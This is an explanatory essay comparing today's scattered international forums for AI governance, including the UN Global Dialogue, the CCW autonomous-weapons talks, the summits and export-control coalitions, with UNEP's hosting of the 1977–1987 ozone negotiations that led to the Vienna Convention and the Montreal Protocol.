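# International forums for AI talks compared with UNEP's hosting of the ozone negotiations

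## The two cases and the terms used to compare them

The ozone layer is a part of the stratosphere, some 15 to 35 kilometres up, where ozone gas absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. They are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned of this in 1974, and in 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported a "hole" that opened in the layer over Antarctica each spring. To address the problem, governments negotiated two treaties under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP): the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Every country has since ratified both, and according to the UNEP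 Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018), the layer should recover by around the middle of this century.

The Vienna Convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and procedures and leaves specific limits to later agreements. Its parties promise to take appropriate measures against damage to the ozone layer, do research and exchange information. It does not limit any chemical, but it sets out how its parties may adopt protocols. A protocol is a further treaty under a convention and usually contains the specific limits. The Montreal Protocol originally froze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then cut it in steps to half that level. It also provided for a freeze on halons (used in fire extinguishers) and restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. The parties later extended it, and by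 the end of 2002 it also had control measures for carbon tetrachloride, methyl bromide and other substances, a fund for developing countries and a procedure for cases of non-compliance, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003).

AI has no counterpart to UNEP. Governments discuss it in many forums. A forum here means any body, conference or regular meeting in which governments negotiate or issue joint texts. Some deal with AI in general, and others with weapons or the sale of advanced chips. The sharpest arguments concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The means of building it are concentrated in very few places. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the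 United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

The question is whether these scattered forums, several of them run by security officials, can produce binding restraint on AI. Binding restraint means a duty under international law that limits the own conduct of the states that accept it.

### Binding and non-binding texts

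A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates duties under international law. Negotiators usually adopt a text, which governments then sign, but for most treaties a signature only signals an intention to join. A state formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. The duties begin for states that have ratified only when the treaty takes effect, which is called its entry into force.

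Negotiators choose the conditions for a treaty's entry into force. The Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals. So no country had to limit itself under the Protocol until most of the large consumers had agreed to do the same. The Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after its adoption. A later amendment took longer. The parties agreed in Beijing in 1999 to control one more substance, bromochloromethane, but that amendment did not enter into force until 2002.

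A declaration or voluntary pledge creates no such duties. A government that ignores one may suffer politically, but it breaks no law. The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which closed the AI summit in India in February 2026, is one example. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations signed at first, and that the document contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian reference page, gives a later total of 91. Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The lack of obligations probably made it easier to endorse, so a long list of endorsers is poor evidence that governments are ready to limit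 themselves.

UN General Assembly resolutions fall in between. The Assembly can set up bodies and organise the UN's own work, and its decisions on these matters take effect, but its requests to states are generally recommendations.

A text can also bind its parties without restraining them much, as the Vienna Convention did before the Protocol existed. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is broadly similar. It sets general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. If a group of states agrees to export controls and stops selling certain chips abroad, its members give up some sales, but the agreement does not limit the AI they build at home.

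### Mandates and the consensus rule

Before negotiating a treaty, states normally give some body a negotiating mandate, which is a decision that instructs it to negotiate and sets the subject, the deadline and the legal force of the intended agreement. The conference that adopted the Vienna Convention gave UNEP a fairly clear mandate, asking it to convene a working group on a protocol for CFCs and to aim for a diplomatic conference in 1987.

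The closest thing to an attempt at this for AI took place in Geneva in November 2026, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework convention with five protocols, each on a type of weapon. Its 128 states parties have been discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. One proposal would have launched negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) records that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report from the conference. That wording does not settle what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding. Løvold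 supports a treaty and is scathing about the result, but the quoted wording alone shows the gap between this text and a mandate like UNEP's.

The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participating state objects. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported wide support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But according to Løvold, Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" was enough to get it removed.

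States can reach some agreements by consensus. The General Assembly created its own AI forum that way in August 2025, though the decision did not require any state to change what it does with AI. Parties to the ozone treaties also try for consensus, but if they fail, they can amend the Protocol by a two-thirds vote. Although an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, a single objector cannot stop the others from adopting it.

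### Universal forums, clubs and the overlap between them

A universal forum is open to all states. The main example for AI is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, though EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

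The Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The UN General Assembly resolution behind it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for a meeting of up to two days a year at which governments and others discuss cooperation and share good practice. The resolution excludes military AI. Each meeting results in a summary by two co-chairs. For the second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". Those understandings will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027, at which the Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue continues. Governments are still working out which subjects deserve priority. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the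 first co-chairs as noting that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

A club is a forum limited to invited or like-minded states, such as the G7 group of large advanced economies. Club members can often agree faster because they are fewer and want similar things, while a universal forum can claim to speak for everyone. The Center on International Cooperation's essay *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) treats this as the central tension of the UN process, since the inclusiveness that gives the process legitimacy also makes it harder to agree on anything of substance.

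Scholars of international relations use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions on one subject, with none in overall charge. The international meetings of summer 2026 illustrate this well. According to Tanner and colleagues, in about six weeks the G7 leaders met AI executives in France, the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva alongside two other UN technology meetings, the United States gathered its partners on chip and mineral supply chains in Washington, and China hosted a conference in Shanghai where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

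Where forums overlap, governments can engage in forum shopping, which means choosing or creating the forum most likely to give the outcome they want. States would be forum shopping if they gave up on the CCW and took their proposed weapons treaty to a body without a consensus rule. Løvold argues that states serious about such a treaty now have to look elsewhere. Forum shopping can get around a veto, and it also lets a government that dislikes one set of rules put its effort into a rival set.

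A security-led forum has a military or national security purpose and is usually staffed by defence, disarmament or export-control officials. Examples include the CCW talks and the conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. An export-control coalition, a group of states that coordinate limits on selling sensitive technology to others, is also security-led. The oldest one relevant to AI is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps shared lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses.

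### The AI forums in December 2026

| Forum | Convener | Who takes part | Decision method | Latest output | Does the output bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | A different host government each time | Invited governments, companies and civil society groups | The host leads the drafting; each government chooses whether to endorse | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Two co-chairs write a summary; governments are to seek agreed wording for 2027 | 18-page co-chairs' summary, 8 September 2026 | No |
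| REAIM conferences | Rotating hosts, beginning with the Netherlands and South Korea | Invited governments, companies and researchers | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Declaration from the conference in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | No |
| UN weapons convention (CCW) talks | The convention's states parties, with UN support | 128 states parties; campaign groups observe | Consensus | Decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", 21 November 2026 | No; a binding protocol remains possible |
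| Export-control coalitions | The member states | About 40 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia but not China | Consensus on shared lists; each state applies them through its own law | Shared control lists, revised from time to time | Not under international law; national export laws bind sellers |
| US-China talks | The two governments | The United States and China | Both must agree | Statements by each government after meetings | No |

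None of these outputs creates a duty under international law to limit AI, for reasons that differ by forum. The summits and the REAIM conferences invite endorsements and do not aim to write treaties. The CCW can adopt binding protocols and has done so for other weapons, but any party can block a new one. The Global Dialogue has the widest membership but no authority over military AI, so even a successful session in New York would leave weapons to the security-led forums. The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

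Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative behind the Washington meeting, is close to the export-control coalitions, but it aims to secure its members' access to chips, minerals and AI infrastructure rather than to deny technology to others. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to its non-binding founding declaration. Its June 2026 summit also produced a statement in favour of AI growth, signed by the United States and 34 other countries. Because the group formed for nearly the opposite purpose, there is no good reason to expect it to support restraint.

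### Three views of where rules should come from

Some writers want a single UN body to host AI talks among all states, as UNEP hosted the ozone negotiations. Others would build rules through several smaller forums, letting willing states go ahead in the hope that more will join. A third group favors direct talks between the United States and China because they think limits on frontier AI mean little unless both countries accept them.

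Much of the disagreement is about what made the ozone treaty possible. If UNEP's handling of the talks brought reluctant governments to accept limits, a similar host for AI talks would be worth a long diplomatic effort. But the main CFC producers may have agreed because limits had come to suit them, or at least to cost them little. In that case, a new host would change much less, and the interests of the US and China would matter more than the venue.

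Supporters and critics of smaller forums also disagree about consensus. Supporters can point to Geneva as proof that a body in which Russia and the United States each hold a veto will not write rules against their wishes. Critics reply that a treaty without the major military powers would not cover the most advanced weapons, so the veto only reveals a refusal that would exist anyway.

In security-led forums, defence and export-control officials have the expertise to write precise limits, and their governments listen to them. But their job is also to preserve an advantage over rivals, so they have good reason to restrict what others can obtain and less reason to restrict their own side. Security officials have sometimes accepted limits on their own forces in arms control treaties, usually in return for equal limits on an adversary. Whether they would do so for AI depends partly on whether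 each side could check what the other was building.

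## How UNEP ran the ozone negotiations, 1977 to 1987

UNEP took up the ozone layer in 1977, ten years before governments agreed to limit any of the chemicals that damage it. The agency, based in Nairobi, was then five years old. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist, was its Executive Director from 1975 to 1992. He could not force governments to act, but the member states on UNEP's Governing Council could instruct him to convene negotiations. They did so in stages, beginning with research.

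### From research to a mandate, 1977 to 1981

Officials and scientists met in Washington in 1977 and drew up the World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, a programme of research on the atmosphere and the effects of ultraviolet radiation. In May, UNEP's Governing Council urged governments to support the plan. It also set up the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, a scientific body that reviewed new research and wrote assessments for governments.

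UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) lists later Council decisions that went further. In April 1980 the Council recommended that governments cut their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs, and stop adding capacity to make them. In May 1981 it decided to start work on a global framework convention and created a working group of legal and technical experts to draft it.

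By then several governments had acted on their own. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway brought in similar bans over the next few years. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, included several large CFC producers. In 1980 it instead stopped its members from adding capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and told them to cut CFC use in aerosols by 30% from the 1976 level. When the treaty talks began, each side wanted the rest of the world to adopt its approach.

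### The working group and the Toronto Group, 1982 to 1985

The working group met seven times, starting in Stockholm in January 1982 and finishing in Geneva in January 1985. Finland, Norway and Sweden wrote the draft convention that it discussed in Stockholm. After that, UNEP's staff circulated revised drafts between meetings, collected governments' comments and wrote background papers on matters such as the cost of a secretariat. Eight governments contributed money or meeting rooms. Any state could attend, and 50 did at least once, but only 17 attended all four formal sessions. Argentina was the only developing country among them.

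The convention itself was fairly easy to agree on. The experts argued about how to settle disputes between parties, and about whether the European Community could join without any of its member states, but they had a nearly complete text by early 1985. Limits on CFCs were much harder to agree on. The three Nordic countries had proposed some in 1983, and in October 1984 they submitted a joint draft protocol with Canada and the United States. These five countries were the core of the Toronto Group, named after the city where its members had met to agree on a common position.

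The October meeting in Geneva opened with a science briefing. UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work* (1984) summarizes the main points made by Robert Watson, a NASA scientist. Measurements showed no trend in total ozone between 1970 and 1980. Models now predicted that steady CFC production would eventually destroy 3% to 5% of the ozone layer, down from 18% about five years earlier. But Watson warned that losses could accelerate sharply once chlorine passed a certain concentration. Several experts concluded that a protocol was not yet needed. Others replied that environmental decisions often have to be made before there is certainty.

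The two sides then disagreed about what to limit. The European Community proposed that every country cap its production capacity, as its own members had done. Its expert argued that CFC production would have to grow sevenfold to cause a 3.5% loss of ozone, whereas the cap would never let European output rise by more than half. Critics replied that the cap would have no effect for years, and that it would protect existing producers' market shares and force developing countries to keep buying from them.

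By January 1985 Canada was speaking for six countries, and the working group had two rival texts:

- The Toronto Group offered each country a choice of four limits. A country could cut its aerosol use of CFCs by 80% within four years, or ban all aerosol uses that it did not consider essential. It could also combine a 70% aerosol cut with a cap on production capacity, or reduce its total CFC use by 20%.
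- The European Community wanted no increase in capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12, and a cut of at least 30% in aerosol use from the 1976 level.

Each side had a reasonable technical objection to the other's proposal. An aerosol ban reduces emissions once, and growth in refrigeration, foams and solvents can then cancel the gain. A cap well above current output has no effect until output has grown a good deal. But the two sides also disagreed about who would have to change, and neither proposal would have required much change from its own sponsors. The US expert praised the choice of four options partly because it would reward governments for what they had already done. The Community's expert complained that the Toronto text did not require its sponsors to limit production.

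The experts could not choose between the two texts, so they sent both to the diplomatic conference as alternatives. In his closing remarks, Tolba told the experts that production of the two main CFCs in 1983 was 21% below its 1974 peak but had risen by about 7% in a year. He also thanked industry representatives for attending regularly, because he thought a treaty would need their cooperation.

A small Cold War dispute arose at the same meeting. The Soviet expert objected that the West German delegation included an official from an agency in West Berlin, and the United States, Britain and France rejected the complaint. The chairman had the letters about the dispute printed in an appendix to the report, and the ozone talks continued.

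### Vienna, March 1985: a convention without limits

Thirty-six states took part in the Vienna conference of 18 to 22 March 1985. Tolba served as its secretary-general, and the delegates elected Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat, as president. In his opening speech, *Facing a Distant Threat*, Tolba (1985) pointed out that earlier environmental treaties had dealt with damage people could already see, while governments would now be acting against a loss of ozone that nobody had yet clearly measured.

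The conference adopted the convention on the last day but could not agree on a protocol, so it passed a separate resolution, which appears in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985). The resolution gave UNEP the mandate for a new working group and a 1987 conference. It also asked governments to sponsor a workshop, under UNEP's patronage, on future CFC production and the costs and effects of different controls, and urged all states to control their emissions "to the maximum extent practicable" in the meantime.

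The resolution did not oblige any country to cut CFCs, and support for it was uneven. According to UNEP, Japan said that any decision to continue work on a protocol should wait for the Coordinating Committee's next results. Japan also held that each country should decide for itself how to control emissions. The Governing Council still gave Tolba a matching instruction in May 1985.

UNEP also became the convention's interim secretariat. Tolba offered to pay part of the cost for the first two or three years if UNEP's Environment Fund had the money. This helped because the same staff could keep preparing drafts, inviting delegations and arranging science reviews while governments were still deciding whether to ratify.

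### Workshops and science between the conferences

When the talks resumed, William Mansfield, Tolba's deputy, blamed their failure in 1985 on disagreement over the science and over control strategies, and on an inability to accommodate different viewpoints (Mansfield 1986, *Opening Statement*). Governments had therefore decided to study the problem together before negotiating again.

The Italian government and the European Commission sponsored a workshop on economics in Rome in May 1986. Participants learned that the early aerosol bans had only delayed growth in total CFC production, which was rising again as other uses grew. In June, UNEP and the US Environmental Protection Agency held a conference on the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. Another workshop, in Leesburg, Virginia, compared ways of controlling CFCs against agreed criteria. Mansfield later urged negotiators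 to work in "the spirit of Leesburg".

Much of the work on the ozone agreement happened outside the formal talks run by UNEP. The Toronto Group prepared its positions separately, the European Community had to agree on its own among its member governments, which numbered twelve by 1986, and some countries kept tightening their national rules. Even the workshops depended partly on other sponsors. UNEP brought the results back into the formal talks. By December 1986 it had given delegates five background documents, including summaries of the science and reports from the workshops.

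The negotiators in Geneva also had stronger and more worrying scientific evidence than in 1985. An international assessment sponsored by NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and others confirmed that rising CFC emissions could cause significant ozone loss. The hole over Antarctica was an obvious reason for concern, but Mansfield said scientists could not yet definitely attribute it to chemicals.

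### Geneva, December 1986

The new working group soon became known as the Vienna Group. Experts from 25 states came to its opening session in Geneva, from 1 to 5 December 1986, and elected Lang as chairman. UNEP had prepared a fifth revised draft of the protocol, but the article on control measures was still open. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) describes four competing ideas for it:

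- The United States wanted a freeze at about current levels, followed by scheduled cuts that might reach 95%.
- Canada proposed a limit on global emissions, which countries would share out by a formula that gave 75% of the weight to national income and 25% to population.
- Finland, Norway and Sweden offered substitute paragraphs for part of the US text.
- The European Community suggested an interim limit on production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, possibly at the 1986 level, with a review before any further step.

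An expert from one developing country objected that a production limit would prevent countries that imported CFCs from ever making their own. An expert from another objected that Canada's formula would penalise low-income countries. Another delegate warned that a freeze on production would give existing producers a monopoly.

The group also argued about its mandate. The Governing Council had told it to work on CFCs, and half the speakers said this meant it could not discuss other chemicals. The rest replied that the purpose was to protect the ozone layer, so the talks should also cover halons and similar substances. Lang suggested that they discuss only CFCs for now and return to the question by the diplomatic conference.

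The *International Herald Tribune* reported, however, that the Community now proposed a freeze on two CFCs, whereas it had previously been willing to limit production only at 30% above current levels. Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, complained that the Community's negotiators lacked a sufficient mandate from their governments. Lang held informal consultations and, in his personal capacity, wrote a note combining parts of the different proposals. Delegates did not endorse it, but many wanted it in the report as a starting point for the next session.

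The Community then asked to postpone that session from February to April 1987, because its ministers would not settle their position until late March. Several delegations refused, saying that everyone had known the date since September 1985. The question went to Tolba, and the session opened in February as planned.

### Vienna, February 1987

The Vienna Group met again from 23 to 27 February 1987. The US representative was impatient. Another quarter of a million tons of CFCs had entered the atmosphere since December, and many Americans thought some governments were putting short-term economic gains first. As evidence, the representative pointed to the industry members of those governments' delegations.

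But the Community had changed its position again. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on this session, the Community now supported an early freeze on production in countries that made CFCs and on imports in those that did not. It also accepted that some reduction might be sensible before the first full review, if industry had enough time to adjust. It still wanted to control production, mainly because it thought other methods were too complicated. Most other experts who addressed this preferred a formula that also took account of imports and exports.

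Lang divided the work among four smaller groups, on science, trade, developing countries and control measures. The trade group drafted an article against countries that stayed outside the treaty. The developing-country group agreed that poorer countries had contributed very little to the problem but disagreed about how much more CFC they should be allowed to use. Some experts favored exempting them from limits altogether, while others favored letting them increase their use up to the world average per person.

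On control measures, Lang again wrote the text himself after talking to delegations. His draft proposed a freeze at 1986 levels within one to three years, followed by a cut of between 10% and 50%. It left two possible voting rules in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark wording they have not agreed. One rule required two-thirds of the parties to confirm the cut before it took effect, while the other let it take effect unless two-thirds decided otherwise. The choice between them would determine whether supporters or opponents of the cut had to find the votes.

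By the end of the session, UNEP had used up much of the money it had reserved for the talks and for bringing experts from developing countries, and it asked governments for more. Only eight states had ratified the Vienna Convention. A protocol could not take effect before the convention did, so some experts feared that real cuts were a decade away.

### Tolba's text, Geneva, April 1987

Tolba worried that European and American delegates had left Vienna with different predictions of ozone loss, and that governments might use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. UNEP therefore brought the main modelling teams together in Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April. Each team ran its model on the same nine scenarios for controlling CFCs. The results were very similar, and the differences between models were mostly smaller than each model's own margin of error. The models predicted that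 a true worldwide freeze on CFC emissions would keep ozone loss below 2% by 2050. The results also indicated that regulating CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone would not be enough.

After the meeting, it was much harder to oppose controls on the grounds that scientists disagreed, though European CFC manufacturers still questioned the growth rates in the scenarios. Japan complained that UNEP had not invited it.

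When the Vienna Group met in Geneva from 27 to 30 April, Tolba came in person and proposed a complete phase-out. Production and use would freeze in 1990 at 1986 levels and then fall by 20% every two years, reaching zero by 2000. Scientific reviews every four years would check whether further cuts were necessary. Norway and Sweden welcomed the plan. The Community was willing to accept an automatic 20% cut, which it considered the strictest limit that enough countries would sign. Japan also warned that strict measures would lose support.

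Tolba then took over the most difficult part of the negotiation, chairing the sub-group on control measures. He consulted privately with the heads of delegations, some of whom had to check with their capitals before agreeing to anything, and then issued a draft article in his own name. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April session includes his text and his account of what the delegations had accepted. There was general agreement to freeze CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113, and to cut production by 20% two to four years after the freeze. A further cut of 30% and the voting rule for it remained in brackets.

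Even this was less settled than it sounded. The Community's representative said that its proposals covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12, and that adding other chemicals would depend on the science. When a delegate objected that halons lay outside the group's mandate, Tolba agreed to ask the Governing Council to widen the mandate. Some delegations complained that others had stuck to fixed positions. Still, in about two years governments had moved from two incompatible texts to a single draft that included a freeze and a cut. Historians disagree about how much of this progress was due to UNEP and how much to changes in what the main producers wanted.

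A drawback of the private talks was that most delegations did not take part. Colombia reserved its position on the session's report because the working papers had not come out in Spanish. Ghana pointed out that few experts from developing countries were helping to prepare the protocol. Tolba promised earlier translations and more help with attendance, and asked developing countries to respond when he invited them.

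Governments agreed to meet in Brussels at the end of June to continue the talks on control measures, again with Tolba in the chair. Lawyers would meet in The Hague in July to prepare a seventh revised draft, and delegations would hold a last preparatory meeting in Montreal in the week before the conference.

### Montreal and the rules of the Protocol

Fifty-five states and the European Community took part in the Montreal conference, which opened on 14 September 1987 and adopted the Protocol two days later. Environmental groups such as Greenpeace and the Natural Resources Defense Council attended as observers. At the Vienna conference two years earlier, the only non-governmental observers had represented industry and commerce.

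The limits in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) were stricter than those in Tolba's April draft. After the freeze, each party had to cut its consumption of the listed CFCs to 80% of the 1986 level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. Countries that made CFCs had to reduce their production on the same schedule, with a small extra allowance for supplying developing countries and for shifting production between parties. The text therefore controlled both production, as the Community had wanted, and use, as the Toronto Group had wanted. The treaty also covered halons, with a freeze but no cuts.

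The 50% cut was automatic. To cancel it, opponents needed a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of the parties' total consumption.

Several provisions made it easier for particular governments to join. A country with CFC plants already under construction could add their output to its 1986 baseline, within limits, if its laws had provided for them before 1987. This helped the Soviet Union, which had plants in its five-year plan. Members of the European Community could meet their consumption limits jointly. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay the limits for ten years.

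**Trade with countries outside the treaty.** The negotiators worried that CFC production would move to countries that did not join. The US representative had said in April that the treaty should make it unprofitable to stay out. Article 4 therefore required each party to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within one year of the Protocol's entry into force. Within three years the parties were to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and each party that did not object to the list would then ban imports of those products from non-parties. Within five years they were to decide whether it was feasible to restrict imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them. They also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and could not offer new subsidies for such exports.

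From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when it calculated its consumption, so selling CFCs to them would use up part of its allowance. Unlike today's controls on AI chips, these trade limits came with limits on what the parties themselves could make and use.

Treating non-parties differently raised a legal problem under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the time. UNEP arranged for a GATT lawyer to advise the negotiators in April. The lawyer thought an exception for measures to protect life and health would cover the trade article, but warned that a longer list of goods would make a challenge more likely. Only GATT's members could decide such a case. The final text also let parties keep importing from a non-party, despite the trade ban, if they judged that it was fully complying with the limits.

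Earlier drafts of the Montreal Protocol required only nine ratifications, from any countries, for it to enter into force. Nine small consumers could have brought the treaty into force while the large producers stayed out. The final text prevented this by requiring eleven ratifications from countries that accounted for two-thirds of 1986 consumption, but this meant that a few large consumers together could have delayed the treaty. The Protocol also could not enter into force before the Vienna Convention did, or before 1 January 1989. The European Community declared in Montreal that all its members would sign, and that they would ratify the convention in time for the Protocol to start on that date.

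The Protocol separated amendments, which each country had to ratify, from adjustments, which changed the size or timing of limits on chemicals already listed. The parties had to seek consensus on an adjustment, but if they failed, they could adopt it by a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the listed chemicals. The adjustment then bound every party, including those that had voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

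The parties used this power at meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 to replace the 50% limit on the original CFCs with a complete phase-out by 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and a later schedule for developing countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the Copenhagen adjustments took effect for all parties on 22 September 1993. The London Amendment, which put more chemicals under control, had 65 ratifications by July 1993 and bound only the parties that had ratified it.

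## The case for one universal host for AI talks

By the mid-1980s, a government that wanted a say in international rules on CFCs had one main set of meetings to attend. A government with an interest in AI now has to follow at least six kinds of forum, and supporters of a universal host think this is a large part of why none of these forums has produced binding restraint. They want the UN to do for AI roughly what UNEP did for the ozone layer, by bringing all governments into the same talks and keeping those talks going until general duties lead to specific limits.

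Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of treaties. They found good arguments on both sides and concluded that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be better than the present patchwork, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

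### What a single forum could do

A single forum would leave governments less room for forum shopping, which Cihon and colleagues illustrate with the history of intellectual property. The UN Conference on Trade and Development tried to address intellectual property as a trade issue, but developed countries pushed it first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. The United States has led most of the successful shifts between forums. If one forum had undisputed charge of AI, a government that disliked a proposal would have to argue against it there or publicly walk out. Cihon and colleagues claim only that a well-designed body may deter forum shopping, and they think the practice can help when talks have stalled.

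A universal forum would also include states that the clubs leave out. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states were not represented in seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, 2026). Most of the 118 are developing countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Delhi summit that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (UN India, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

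Including every country in the talks is partly a matter of fairness, but it also has a practical purpose. The ozone negotiators worried that CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty. Similarly, a company that could not train a model in one country might build its data centre in another, so limits that only a few states accept could be easy to avoid.

The ozone treaty gave developing countries reasons to join, first a ten-year delay and later a fund. A universal AI forum could offer them access to computing power and training. The comparison is limited, though, because developing countries expected to use more CFCs as they grew richer and so had something to give up, while most states have no frontier AI industry to restrain. These states could usefully promise not to host unregulated data centres, but the few countries where companies build the most capable models would still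 have to adopt the main limits.

Cost is another reason to prefer a single forum. Every extra forum needs its own staff and technical advisers, and people who understand machine learning are scarce and expensive. Small governments and campaign groups have to choose which meetings to attend. Cihon and colleagues saw this problem in environmental policy, where the number of overlapping treaties made it harder for countries to take part. They thought it was already appearing in AI by 2020.

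A permanent host can also keep talks going when governments are not yet ready to accept limits. After governments failed to agree on a protocol in 1985, UNEP's staff kept circulating drafts and arranging workshops. The AI summits have a different host government each time and no permanent staff to maintain an unfinished text between meetings. Cihon and colleagues note that successful agreements, such as those on trade and ozone, tended to gain members and become stricter over time.

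Their argument about coordination is a bigger problem for anyone who takes UNEP as the model. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace some CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. This made climate policy harder, and the protocol's parties did not agree to reduce HFCs until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Cihon and colleagues blame the lack of any central authority over environmental treaties. UNEP hosted the ozone talks, but other treaty bodies did not have to defer to it. An AI host with the same role would therefore bring order to talks on one subject, but those talks could still produce rules that clash with rules made elsewhere. Limits on computing power would be especially likely to clash with other rules, because nearly every use of AI depends on computing power.

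### The scientific panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. UN members had already committed to the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 agreement on digital policy. The UN's press release on the vote, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, gives the new bodies' purpose as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides, which is quite different from restraining frontier AI.

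The UN chose the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Lederer reports in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* that they include two Americans and two Chinese experts. The panel must publish a yearly report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI.

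The Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on its membership. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Particle News' *UN General Assembly appoints 40-member scientific panel on AI after recorded vote*. Ukraine objected to a Russian member. The US representative objected to the panel and the Dialogue themselves, calling them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

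In 2018, Canada and France proposed a similar body, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They took it to the G7, where the United States vetoed it in 2019. Its supporters then moved the talks to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the General Assembly, the United States had one vote among 193 and could not stop the later panel. This is an advantage of a universal forum with majority voting, at least for creating bodies that can work without American cooperation.

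The panel does need some cooperation from AI companies, however. UNEP's scientific committee could draw on atmospheric measurements that many governments and universities had made. But much of the evidence on frontier AI belongs to the companies that build the models, so a panel that reviews existing research depends on what they are willing to publish or share.

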